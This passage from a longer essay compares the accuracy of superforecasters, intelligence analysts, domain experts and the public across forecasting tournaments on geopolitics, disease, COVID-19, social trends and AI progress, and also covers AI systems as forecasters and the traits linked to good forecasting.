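In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepted messages. He attributed the finding to an unnamed participant in the project. Later writers usually support the figure with an unpublished 2015 study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues. Goldstein managed the tournament for IARPA, and the study covers 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Ignatius can't have relied on its final results, because fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when his column appeared.

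The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market on the agencies' classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. For example, when a contract that pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon trades at 60 cents, the forecast is about a 60% chance of a test. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that the analysts traded for points to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts before the market's funding ran out in 2020.

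Goldstein and colleagues compared this market with about 20 ways of combining the volunteers' forecasts. The most accurate, a formula called All Surveys Logit, scored 0.15 on the study's version of the Brier score, compared with 0.23 for the analysts. The more exact figure of 34.7% comes from this comparison. The researchers picked the formula after seeing the results, so luck could have inflated its lead, but they replied that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it.

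All Surveys Logit took the latest forecasts from selected volunteers who had stated their probabilities directly. It gave more weight to people with a good record, relevant expertise and promising results on psychological tests, and then pushed the average closer to 0% or 100%. Martin's analysis includes a similar adjustment, which turns an average probability *p* into

*p*^1.5 / (*p*^1.5 + (1 − *p*)^1.5)

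The adjustment raises an average forecast of 70% to 78%, which helps when a crowd is too cautious. If events that the crowd rates at 70% happen 80% of the time, the adjustment improves the crowd's expected Brier score from 0.170 to 0.160 without anyone in it needing to know more.

### The formula or the forecasters

The analysts' forecasts did not go through any such formula. As technicalities and colleagues point out, the two groups therefore differed in method as well as people, so the 34.7% can't be credited to the people alone. Two of these reviewers, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, give a fairer comparison in IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023). The Good Judgment Project also ran a prediction market for some of its volunteers, which was 10% more accurate than the analysts' market, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

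| How the project combined its forecasts | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Best formula | 34.7% better |
| Prediction market | 10% better, not statistically significant |
| Plain average | Notably worse |

Volunteers from much the same pool did either far better than the analysts or worse, depending on the method used to combine the volunteers' forecasts. Yagudin thinks it plausible that the best formula would have dramatically improved the analysts' forecasts too. Nobody has published a test of this, and much information about the analysts' market is still classified.

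AI Impacts quotes a statement that supports the same conclusion. The speaker said the project had beaten the analysts' market by 25% or 30%, and that the superforecasters had beaten the project's own market by about as much. If both figures are right, the two markets must have been about equally accurate.

The study also did not isolate the superforecasters, because All Surveys Logit also drew on ordinary volunteers, who far outnumbered them. Even members of the project's team blurred the distinction in a 2017 paper, writing that superforecasters had outperformed analysts by roughly 30%. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler have since admitted that imprecise language on Good Judgment's website added to the confusion. They say the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. Superforecasters did not have their own prediction market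 until the tournament's fourth year, after Goldstein had collected his data.

They do offer an indirect argument. In that fourth year, the superforecasters' market was about as accurate as the All Surveys Logit formula on the same questions. The formula had beaten the analysts' market by about a third the year before, so the superforecasters' market would probably have beaten the analysts' market too. This avoids the problem of method, because both groups would have been trading in a market. But the argument combines results from two years with different questions, and the superforecasters' market and the formula may have differed in accuracy even though the difference was not statistically significant.

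It would also compare the best 2% of one group with everyone who took part in the other. The best 2% of the analysts would have been about 86 people, and they might have been very good forecasters.

Longterm Wiki's summary of Good Judgment's record still repeats the original claim, putting the superforecasters' lead over CIA analysts at roughly 30%. Martin is closer to the evidence in crediting the project's victory over the analysts to training, teamwork and methods of combining forecasts.

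### Whether the analysts were specialists

Intelligence analysts tend to specialise, but the market's questions covered the whole world. Christian Ruhl, commenting on the review by technicalities and colleagues, pointed out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble. Analysts could choose their questions, so perhaps most kept to their own fields, but they may also have treated the market as a game or a chance to try something new. If so, many were what Tetlock calls dilettantes, and we would learn little about the value of knowing a subject from even a fair contest between the two markets.

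The analysts who traded may not have been typical either. One intelligence professional told Samotin and colleagues that the market seemed meant for bored colleagues without a real job. Another commenter on the review noted that the project's volunteers received $150 in gift cards for a year's work, which might have made them try harder than analysts playing for points. Secret information could even have hurt the analysts' forecasts, since experiments have found that people give it more weight than public information of the same quality.

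Analysts normally give their views in written reports. For *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (2018), Stastny and Lehner had five other analysts read such reports and estimate the probabilities they implied. The analysts' prediction market was significantly more accurate than the resulting 99 forecasts, which came from 41 reports. If Stastny and Lehner are right, the volunteers' lead over ordinary intelligence reporting was larger than their lead over the market.

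Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, disputed this conclusion. The readers had also made their own forecasts, and those whose own forecasts were more accurate also extracted more accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across only five readers. The scores may therefore have measured the readers' skill more than the reports' quality.

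Secret information clearly helps on some questions. IFP says that US intelligence described the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine as "notable" from early December 2021 and later as "very high". Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did not put the chance of an invasion above 50% until mid-February 2022, shortly before it happened. This is only one case, and people remember it because of how it ended, but outsiders will often be at a disadvantage when the best evidence is a satellite photograph or an intercepted order.

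### Forecasting outbreaks of disease

Specialists are easier to identify in public health. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Hypermind, a forecasting company, ran a contest on infectious diseases from January 2019 to March 2020. Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021) report in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* that 562 volunteers answered at least one of 61 questions about 19 diseases. A typical question asked how many cases of a disease a country would report by a certain date, and offered several ranges. Questions stayed open for 47 days on average, with a range of one week to more than nine months.

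Just over half of the participants were public-health professionals, and 15% worked in other health-related fields. Hypermind also invited people who had forecast well in its markets on politics and business, and 132 of them took part. Only 11 of these 132 had a background in health.

Sell and colleagues describe the top ten people on the final leaderboard, and their figures can be used to calculate how well each kind of participant was represented.

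| Background | Participants | Number in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Health and a forecasting record | 11 | 2 |
| Forecasting record only | 121 | 3 |
| Health only | About 377 | 5 |
| Neither | About 53 | 0 |

Of the people with both kinds of background, 18% reached the top ten, compared with 2.5% of those with only a forecasting record and 1.3% of those with only a background in health. The winner was both a public-health professional and one of Hypermind's skilled forecasters. Ten people are too few to prove much. The contest's points system also favoured those who answered many questions, so a practised forecaster who enjoys such contests could have finished ahead of an equally accurate but busier epidemiologist.

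Emile Servan-Schreiber of Hypermind and his colleagues later compared the two groups directly in an unpublished extension of the study. According to technicalities and colleagues, it is the only study to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were about 3% more accurate. On a Brier score of 0.25, that is a difference of less than 0.01. IFP adds that experts who were also experienced forecasters did best.

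The true difference between forecasters and experts might be larger. The experts had volunteered for a forecasting contest, so they were probably keener on forecasting than most of their colleagues. Participants could also see an average of recent forecasts after making their first forecast on a question. Anyone who then moved towards that average would have made the two groups' forecasts more alike.

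This contest also shows how much a formula can improve the forecasts of one set of people. On the 54 questions added after the Hypermind forecasters had joined, the average participant scored 0.466, no better than someone who gave every answer the same probability. The plain average of everybody's forecasts scored 0.331. Keeping only the most recent 30% of forecasts lowered this to 0.276, and the full formula, which also weighted people by their record and made the result more extreme, scored 0.245. The full formula therefore improved on the plain average by 26% with the same forecasters, which is most of the margin by which the Good Judgment Project supposedly outperformed the analysts.

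### The COVID-19 pandemic

In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) describe 13 weekly surveys of people who model infectious diseases, who answered questions about the new coronavirus in the United States from February to May 2020. Metaculus joined for the last four surveys, giving its users up to eight of the questions each week and 30 hours to answer them. The experts answered the same questions separately. Most of the questions were about the number of cases or deaths that the country or a state would report one to three weeks later.

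Metaculus published its own analysis of the first eight questions with clear outcomes. On four of them, participants assigned probabilities to ranges. The Metaculus crowd did better than the experts on all four, with an average Brier score of 0.30 against 0.66. A ninth question asked for the number of cases on 26 April, but its literal wording referred to the previous day's figure. Metaculus left it out because its users had disagreed about what it meant. The experts did better on that question, but including it would still have left the crowd well ahead, with an average of about 0.46 against the experts' 0.68.

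The other four questions asked for a number. The crowd's median forecast was wrong by 11.2% on average, and the experts' by 25.8%.

| Question | Experts' error | Metaculus users' error |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the United States | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Deaths in Illinois | 16.9% | 23.3% |
| Deaths in Louisiana | 24.1% | 3.0% |
| New daily cases in Georgia | 58.4% | 6.5% |

The experts and the crowd each did better on two of the four. Georgia accounts for nearly all of the difference in their average errors. Without Georgia, the experts' average error would have been 15% and the crowd's 13%.

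The eight questions covered a few weeks of a single epidemic, so they are much weaker evidence than eight questions about unrelated events. They also mainly tested the narrow skill of extending a recent trend and allowing for delays in testing and reporting, because most people whose infections will appear in next week's figures have already caught the disease. Someone who checks the data every day can do that well without knowing much epidemiology. An epidemiologist's knowledge ought to be more useful for judging how an epidemic will develop over several months, or what would happen if schools closed.

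A British survey did ask about the longer term, but it compared specialists with the general public. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 laypeople four questions about the pandemic's effects by the end of that year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts were more accurate than the laypeople as a whole, and more accurate than the quarter of laypeople who did best on a numeracy test.

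Experts and laypeople were both far too optimistic about COVID deaths in Britain. CIDRAP's *Experts' COVID predictions imperfect but better than public's* gives the official death toll at the end of 2020 as 75,346. The median expert had predicted 30,000 and the median layperson 25,000. For each of four questions, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. About three of the four ranges should have contained it if the experts were well calibrated, but on average only 1.8 did. The experts knew more than the public but were still overconfident, like many of the experts in Tetlock's study of politics.

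Recchia and colleagues' result is consistent with the Metaculus one, because people who choose to use a forecasting site are very different from a sample of the public. Comparisons published in 2026 fit the same pattern, though they concern the results of social-science experiments. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 professional economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of an education-policy experiment, and the economists were far more accurate.

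*Forecasting Social Science* (Vivalt and DellaVigna, 2026) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had produced results. Academics were more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in a project's field made no difference. This closely resembles Tetlock's finding that specialists and dilettantes were equally accurate, while students did badly.

### Combining forecasters and specialists

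Good Judgment thinks clients should use both groups. Replying to the review by technicalities and colleagues, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment wrote that it should be superforecasters "and" experts as much as possible, not "vs". The company sells forecasts and advice, so it has a commercial interest in that answer, but there are good reasons to think it is often right.

Averaging the forecasts of two groups, like those of two individuals, helps more when they disagree more. With equal weights, the average beats the better group only if the squared difference between their forecasts is, on average, more than twice the gap between their Brier scores. Suppose forecasters score 0.150 and specialists score 0.155, about 3% worse. The average then beats the forecasters alone if the two groups' forecasts typically differ by more than 10 percentage points. If the specialists scored 0.200, the forecasts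 would have to differ by more than about 32 points.

Equal weights are thus sensible when two groups are about equally accurate and often disagree, as may be true of forecasters and health professionals. If one group is much more accurate, a client should give it more weight. All Surveys Logit, the project's most successful formula, did something similar for individuals, weighting them by both expertise and past accuracy.

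There is little direct evidence that a mixed crowd is best. In the Johns Hopkins contest, the combined forecast of health professionals and skilled forecasters beat every individual participant. But large crowds often beat their individual members, and the published study did not compare the mixed crowd with an equally large crowd of only health professionals or only skilled forecasters. Sell and colleagues call for more research on the best mix of participants.

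People who were both specialists and experienced forecasters did well, and IFP concludes that training specialists in forecasting makes them more accurate. That may be true, but Hypermind had chosen these people because they already forecast well. A proper test would train a random half of a group of specialists and compare their accuracy with that of the rest.

A mixed panel can also keep forecasting during an emergency. Sell and colleagues note that public-health professionals may have no time to forecast when officials need forecasts most, but skilled forecasters from other professions can continue.

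Specialists can also explain the situation behind a probability. IFP quotes the superforecaster Michael Story recounting a remark by Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's adviser early in the pandemic. Cummings had said that some of the most useful material he received was explanations of what was going on, rather than forecasts, and that these helped officials think about their options. Several of the 25 American national security professionals whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed similarly complained about probabilities given without explanation. One estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the analysts' market.

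Samotin and colleagues regard crowd forecasts as a complement to traditional analysis. They asked the same 25 people whether analysts should have to mention such forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement with them, and 60% said yes. Under this requirement, an analyst who put the risk of a coup at 60% when the crowd put it at 20% would have to state what she knew that the crowd did not, or reconsider. Some of the others feared that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality.

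## Who forecast social change and AI progress better

In the contests on politics and disease, forecasters mostly predicted events a few weeks or months ahead. Researchers have also compared specialists with outsiders at predicting how Americans' attitudes would shift over a year and how quickly technologies such as artificial intelligence would improve over several years.

### Twelve trends in a pandemic year

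In spring 2020, a group led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann invited social scientists to forecast 12 monthly measures of American society, including life satisfaction, support for each main party, political polarization, and bias against African Americans and Asian Americans. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two rounds. In the first, 86 teams received data from January 2017 to March 2020 and predicted each of the next 12 months. In the second, 120 teams received six more months of data and predicted the remaining six months. The researchers also gave the first round's data and questions to 802 members of the American public.

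The researchers scored each forecast by dividing its average error by the average month-to-month change in the earlier data. If support for the Republicans had usually moved by one percentage point a month, a team whose forecasts missed by three points on average would score 3. A score of 1 is hard to achieve, because the teams were forecasting up to a year ahead during a pandemic, while the earlier changes were over single months in calmer times. In the first round, the teams' average score ranged from about 1 on the easiest measure to nearly 6 on the hardest.

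Overall, the scientists were no more accurate than the public. They did significantly better on life satisfaction, polarization and two measures of how strongly people associate careers with men, but a further analysis found substantial evidence of a difference only for life satisfaction. The public did not do significantly better than the scientists on any measure. Both groups had more than three years of data, which may have given the public much of the knowledge that would otherwise have required expertise.

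The researchers also compared the teams with three mechanical rules: the historical average, a straight line fitted to past data, and a "random walk" that starts from the latest value and adds changes like those seen in the past. The teams beat all three rules on only one of the 12 measures in the first round and five in the second. On polarization in the second round, the teams' errors were about twice as large as those of the straight line. Beating all three rules was a harsh test, since nobody could have known beforehand which rule would suit which measure. The teams beat the average of the three rules on three measures in the first round and seven in the second.

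Many of the measures shifted abruptly when the pandemic began and then started to return to normal. The teams had mostly based their forecasts on the last values they had seen, so their first-round forecasts were less accurate for the first six months (average score 3.16) than for the last six (2.59), even though the last six were further in the future.

New data improved the teams' forecasts more than practice did. Teams that entered both rounds reduced their error in forecasting the same six months from 2.54 to 1.99 after seeing the spring and summer figures, but teams that joined only for the second round did just as well.

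### Expertise, simple models and past data

Teams were more accurate if one of their members had published research on the topic, which favours specialists. Interdisciplinary teams were also more accurate, which seems to favour breadth. Using simpler statistical models and relying on past data helped too.

However, having published on the topic explained only 0.7% of the variation in accuracy, which the researchers counted as negligible. Using simpler models and having experience of earlier forecasting tournaments each explained about 1%. A team's confidence in its forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy.

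Using past data made more difference, explaining roughly 8% to 10% of the variation in separate analyses. About half of the teams built no model from the data and relied on theory or intuition. In the first round, only the teams that used the data did better than the public. Like Seymour Fox, who knew about earlier textbook projects, many scientists had past data but left it out of their forecasts. The teams chose their own methods, though, so more careful teams may have been more likely to use the data, and their care could explain part of their lead.

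The success of interdisciplinary teams is weak evidence that individual generalists forecast well. A psychologist, an economist and a political scientist make an interdisciplinary team even if each knows only one field. Such a team might do well because its members know more between them, or because their mistakes partly cancel out. It can also include someone who has published on the topic, so a client putting a team together would not have to choose between expertise and breadth.

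It is also unclear how much lasting skill the best teams had. Only one of the top teams from the first round was among the winners of the second. Within the first round, teams' accuracy in odd-numbered months correlated strongly (0.88) with their accuracy in even-numbered ones. But a team that has guessed the right level for June will probably be close in July too, so this correlation is much weaker evidence of lasting skill than being right about two separate developments.

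### Predicting the results of experiments

The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope compared several kinds of academic expertise in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018). They had nearly 10,000 online workers alternate between pressing two keys for ten minutes under 18 schemes of payment or encouragement. Some workers earned money for themselves, some earned it for a charity, and others only heard how well previous workers had done. DellaVigna and Pope then told 208 academic economists and psychologists the results of three schemes and asked them to predict the average number of key presses in the other 15.

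The average of the academics' forecasts was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. Senior and frequently cited academics were no more accurate than the rest. Accuracy also didn't depend on the academics' field or their experience with this kind of online experiment.

As a group, the academics had smaller errors than students and online workers, but the non-experts were about as good at ranking the schemes by effectiveness. Someone who predicts 1,500, 1,600 and 1,700 presses when the true figures are 1,900, 2,000 and 2,100 is wrong by 400 every time but still ranks the schemes correctly. Consulting academics would therefore have helped an employer little in picking the best scheme, but more in budgeting for the payments.

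Vivalt and DellaVigna's later analysis of 100 research projects had a similar result. In both cases, the forecasters were predicting the results of experiments that would soon be over. Specialists and generalists disagree much more about dangers that may be decades away.

### Four months of argument about existential risk

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The 172 questions ranged from developments in the next few years to the chance of human extinction by 2100. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that persuaded others.

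*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Both groups had good reasons to share their best arguments, but after four months neither had persuaded the other much.

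That is puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' theorem. When a well-informed person gives an estimate eight times as high as yours, that is some evidence that yours is too low. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that events will embarrass them. Nobody will score a forecast for 2100 while the forecaster's reputation still depends on it. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

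The first of these observations is weak evidence, because someone who sincerely believes that AI will be safe for a decade and dangerous afterwards would also give moderate short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. The second is stronger evidence, because a person who had listened carefully to the other side for four months should have known roughly what it thought. And if people are more stubborn when feedback is far off, the sceptics should be too, since only a catastrophe could prove them wrong before 2100.

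The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. According to the institute, the concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. They expected even one of the best questions to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point. Most of their disagreement therefore concerned what would happen after 2030, and forecasts for the next few years could do little to settle it.

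### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute published its analysis that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* puts the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants at 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size separates the 50th percentile from about the 57th.

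The experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. In forecasting American attitudes, by contrast, the public did about as well as the social scientists.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, five times the largest gap between groups. Even then, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

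Many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do well on such questions, and specialists can add little. Experts and superforecasters therefore tied partly because the organisers were limited to questions that could be answered within three years.

People's accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to their views on long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were neither clearly more nor clearly less worried about extinction than the least accurate. Their track records therefore don't show which side to trust about 2100, although 38 mostly undramatic questions are only a rough measure of skill.

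### The AI questions

The experts did better on AI. Three of the questions were about how well the best AI system would score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. MATH has problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. A fourth question was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

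| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were badly surprised. If these had been four yes-or-no questions, the experts' probabilities would have had an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, while a constant 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts were clearly less wrong, but a gap of 0.24 on four questions would change an average over 38 questions by only about 0.025, so the two groups could differ this much on AI and still score about the same overall.

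Relying on past rates of change can fail badly with a technology like AI. If the best system on a benchmark gets 5% of the questions right in one year and 14% in the next, a forecaster who adds nine points a year will expect about 40% in the fifth year. But if the ratio of right answers to wrong ones triples each year, the scores will be 5%, 14%, 32%, 59% and 81%. Both patterns fit the first two years, so a forecaster needs some idea of what drives progress to choose between them.

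The causes of progress can also change. Between 2022 and 2025, developers spent far more on computing power and learned to train models to reason through problems step by step, so the rate of progress before 2022 had different causes. Forecasters had hardly any past rate to use for the Olympiad, since no AI had won a medal. Anyone relying on that record would have put the chance of a gold within three years close to zero, as most superforecasters did.

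Superforecasters may have been especially prone to this mistake. They had earned the title in a tournament where most questions resolved with no change, which favours people who are slow to predict change. But the same habit helped forecasters on most of the 38 questions. Anyone who had abandoned past trends altogether would have forecast AI progress better but done worse on other topics.

Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on two questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

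In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did. AI exceeded everyone's expectations and these climate technologies fell short of them, so the specialists were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about the climate technologies. The AI specialists may have understood AI better, or specialists in both fields may have tended to expect a lot from the technology they worked on.

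The AI results can't separate these explanations, because all four outcomes showed rapid progress. People who gave higher numbers therefore scored better, even if they would have given a high number to any claim about AI, much as lower numbers scored better in the 1997 forecasts of nuclear war. Testing whether forecasters can tell which advances will happen would also need questions about advances that did not occur.

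The four questions are also closely linked. Better language models raised scores on all of them, so a person who underestimated language models would have been wrong four times for one reason. Statisticians estimate how many independent questions a linked set is worth with the formula

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *n* is the number of questions and *r* is the average correlation between the results. If the correlation is 0.8, four questions are worth 4 / 3.4, or about 1.2 independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but on any plausible value the AI results are closer to one success for the specialists than to four. The same caution applies to the 12 American trends, which all ran through the same pandemic year.

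### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public about what AI will be able to do and how people will use it. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found few differences between experts and superforecasters in the first three months of surveys. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect faster progress, as they had in 2022.

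By spring 2026, some of these differences had reversed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters also expected artificial general intelligence sooner, in 2047 rather than 2050. The definition required AI to outperform the best professionals at nearly all non-physical work.

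Both groups had also raised their estimates of how much AI would matter by 2040. The panel uses a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Over nine months, the average expert estimate rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster estimate from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. In 2022, the superforecasters had hardly changed their views after four months of argument. Watching the technology improve seems to have changed their views more, although the two projects asked different questions and may not have had the same participants.

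One early result suggests that both groups underestimated AI progress by about the same amount. When the spring survey opened on 20 April, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took people about an hour and a half, according to the testing organisation METR. Experts expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than four-fifths of the rise that experts expected over eight months had appeared in less than three weeks. The two forecasts differed by only six minutes, which is far too little to show which group understood AI better.

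The panel's reports so far mostly compare what the groups believe, not how accurate they have been. The researchers had not yet identified the most accurate panellists when they published the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. They also found large disagreements within each group. For example, a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of a set of hard programming problems by 2030, far more than the typical panellist expected. If such differences persist, knowing who has been right about AI may be more useful than knowing who is a specialist.

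Some questions will be harder to score than others. The question on whether artificial general intelligence has arrived will be settled by whether more than half of panellists agree that it exists, so an expert has to predict both the technology and the opinions of colleagues. Such questions are also easy to misread, because a forecast that 30% of panellists will choose a scenario does not mean that the scenario has a 30% chance of happening. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its launch report after readers found an error in how it had presented one of these questions.

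### AI systems as forecasters

On Metaculus, a team of the ten best AI forecasters has nearly caught up with ten professionals whom the site chose for their records. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, roughly the difference between giving the right answer a 61% chance and giving it 50%. *FutureEval Spring Results*, published in September 2026, puts their lead at 1.25 points early that year, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, puts it at 0.26 points in the summer. Neither of the 2026 leads was statistically significant. These results don't show whether breadth of knowledge helped the AI systems, which have read about almost every field, because the professionals were generalists too and the systems differed from them in much more than what they knew. Metaculus ran eight models with both ordinary and extra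 reasoning, and every one scored better with the extra reasoning, although its built-in knowledge was the same. The site's standard instructions also told its own systems that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street earnings estimates*, compared AI with specialists and found that the startup Samaya's system beat the analysts' estimates 40 times out of 50. Breadth may not be the reason for that result either, because most large American companies report higher earnings than analysts predict, and a system could often win by guessing slightly higher than they do.

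## Whether broad knowledge or habits of thought explain good forecasts

Outsiders have matched specialists in several of these contests and sometimes beaten them. They may know about more subjects, and can draw on economics, history and military affairs where a specialist draws on only one. Or they may forecast differently, by starting from base rates, changing their minds when news arrives and practising on hundreds of questions. If breadth explains their success, an organisation should hire people who have read widely, but if habits explain it, the organisation could teach those habits to the specialists it already employs.

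### Who did well in the tournament

The Good Judgment Project's volunteers took two hours of psychological and political tests before forecasting. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) compared the test results with more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 volunteers made about 199 events over two years. The analysis left out the superforecasters, but including them did not change the findings.

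Some people were reliably better forecasters than others. The researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, and the two groups' accuracy still differed by more than half a standard deviation on the remaining questions. People who forecast one part of the world well also tended to forecast other parts well. Knowing about Greek debt is little help in answering questions about North Korean missiles, so this skill must have come from something more general than expertise in one country.

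The table shows how strongly various traits and behaviours correlated with accuracy. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Trait or behaviour | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts made per question | 0.49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
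| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Describing oneself as a fox | 0.09 |

Actively open-minded thinking means weighing evidence fairly even when it goes against one's own beliefs. It had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy, but the researchers did not count the correlation between being a fox and accuracy as significant.

Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together explained about 10% of the variation in accuracy, while updating and time spent explained about 29%. Together with teamwork and training, all these factors explained 41%.

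Intelligence and political knowledge each still predicted accuracy after the researchers controlled for training, teamwork and open-mindedness, but open-mindedness no longer did. In a fuller model that also included updating and time spent, every factor had some connection with accuracy, though open-mindedness had the weakest.

Updating forecasts seems to be the most important habit, but part of its effect came automatically from the tournament's daily scoring. When Mellers and colleagues scored only people's first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared and the other effects remained. Frequent updaters were therefore good at keeping up with events, but updating did not indicate better initial judgement.

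Knowledge and habits are also hard to separate in these data. People who knew more about politics updated more often, which accounted for part of their greater accuracy. They may have enjoyed the questions more, or following the questions may have taught them more about politics. The researchers assigned training and teamwork at random, so those are the only factors in the table that clearly caused better forecasts.

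Practice may partly make up for lower intelligence. The correlation between accuracy and scores on a test of abstract pattern recognition was 0.22 on the first 50 questions and 0.10 on the last 50. Still, *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that, among traits measured beforehand, intelligence consistently predicted accuracy in data from two seasons of a geopolitical tournament.

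### What the tests measured

None of this shows that breadth across fields helps. "Political knowledge" meant a person's score on two true-or-false tests of current affairs. One item stated that Azerbaijan and Armenia had formally settled their border dispute. A volunteer could get full marks without knowing any biology or medieval history. The tournament was mostly about politics and economics, so the tests measured knowledge of the subject being forecast. The result therefore slightly favours the view that such knowledge is useful.

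The tests did not measure deep expertise either. A leading scholar of the Caucasus would have been sure of the answer about Armenia but might have had to guess the one about foreign investment in India.

The two knowledge tests were also rather unreliable, scoring 0.53 and 0.64 on a scale where 1 means that a test's items give perfectly consistent results. An unreliable test makes a correlation look weaker than it is, so researchers usually correct the correlation by dividing it by the square root of the test's reliability. This raises the correlations with accuracy from 0.18 and 0.20 to about 0.25 for the separate knowledge tests, and from 0.10 to 0.12 for open-mindedness. Political knowledge was probably about twice as closely related to accuracy as open-mindedness was.

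The measure of foxes and hedgehogs was cruder still. Volunteers read a short description of each type and rated themselves on a five-point scale, so a hedgehog who thought he was a fox was counted as a fox. The published table also lists a highest score of 6 on this scale, which means either the measurement or the reporting contains an error. The weak result for foxes is therefore little reason to doubt the larger difference Tetlock found among his experts.

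### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasting error into three parts. Bias is a steady tendency to forecast too high or too low. Lack of information means missing evidence that bears on the outcome. Noise is variation in forecasts that has nothing to do with the outcome, such as a reaction to an irrelevant headline.

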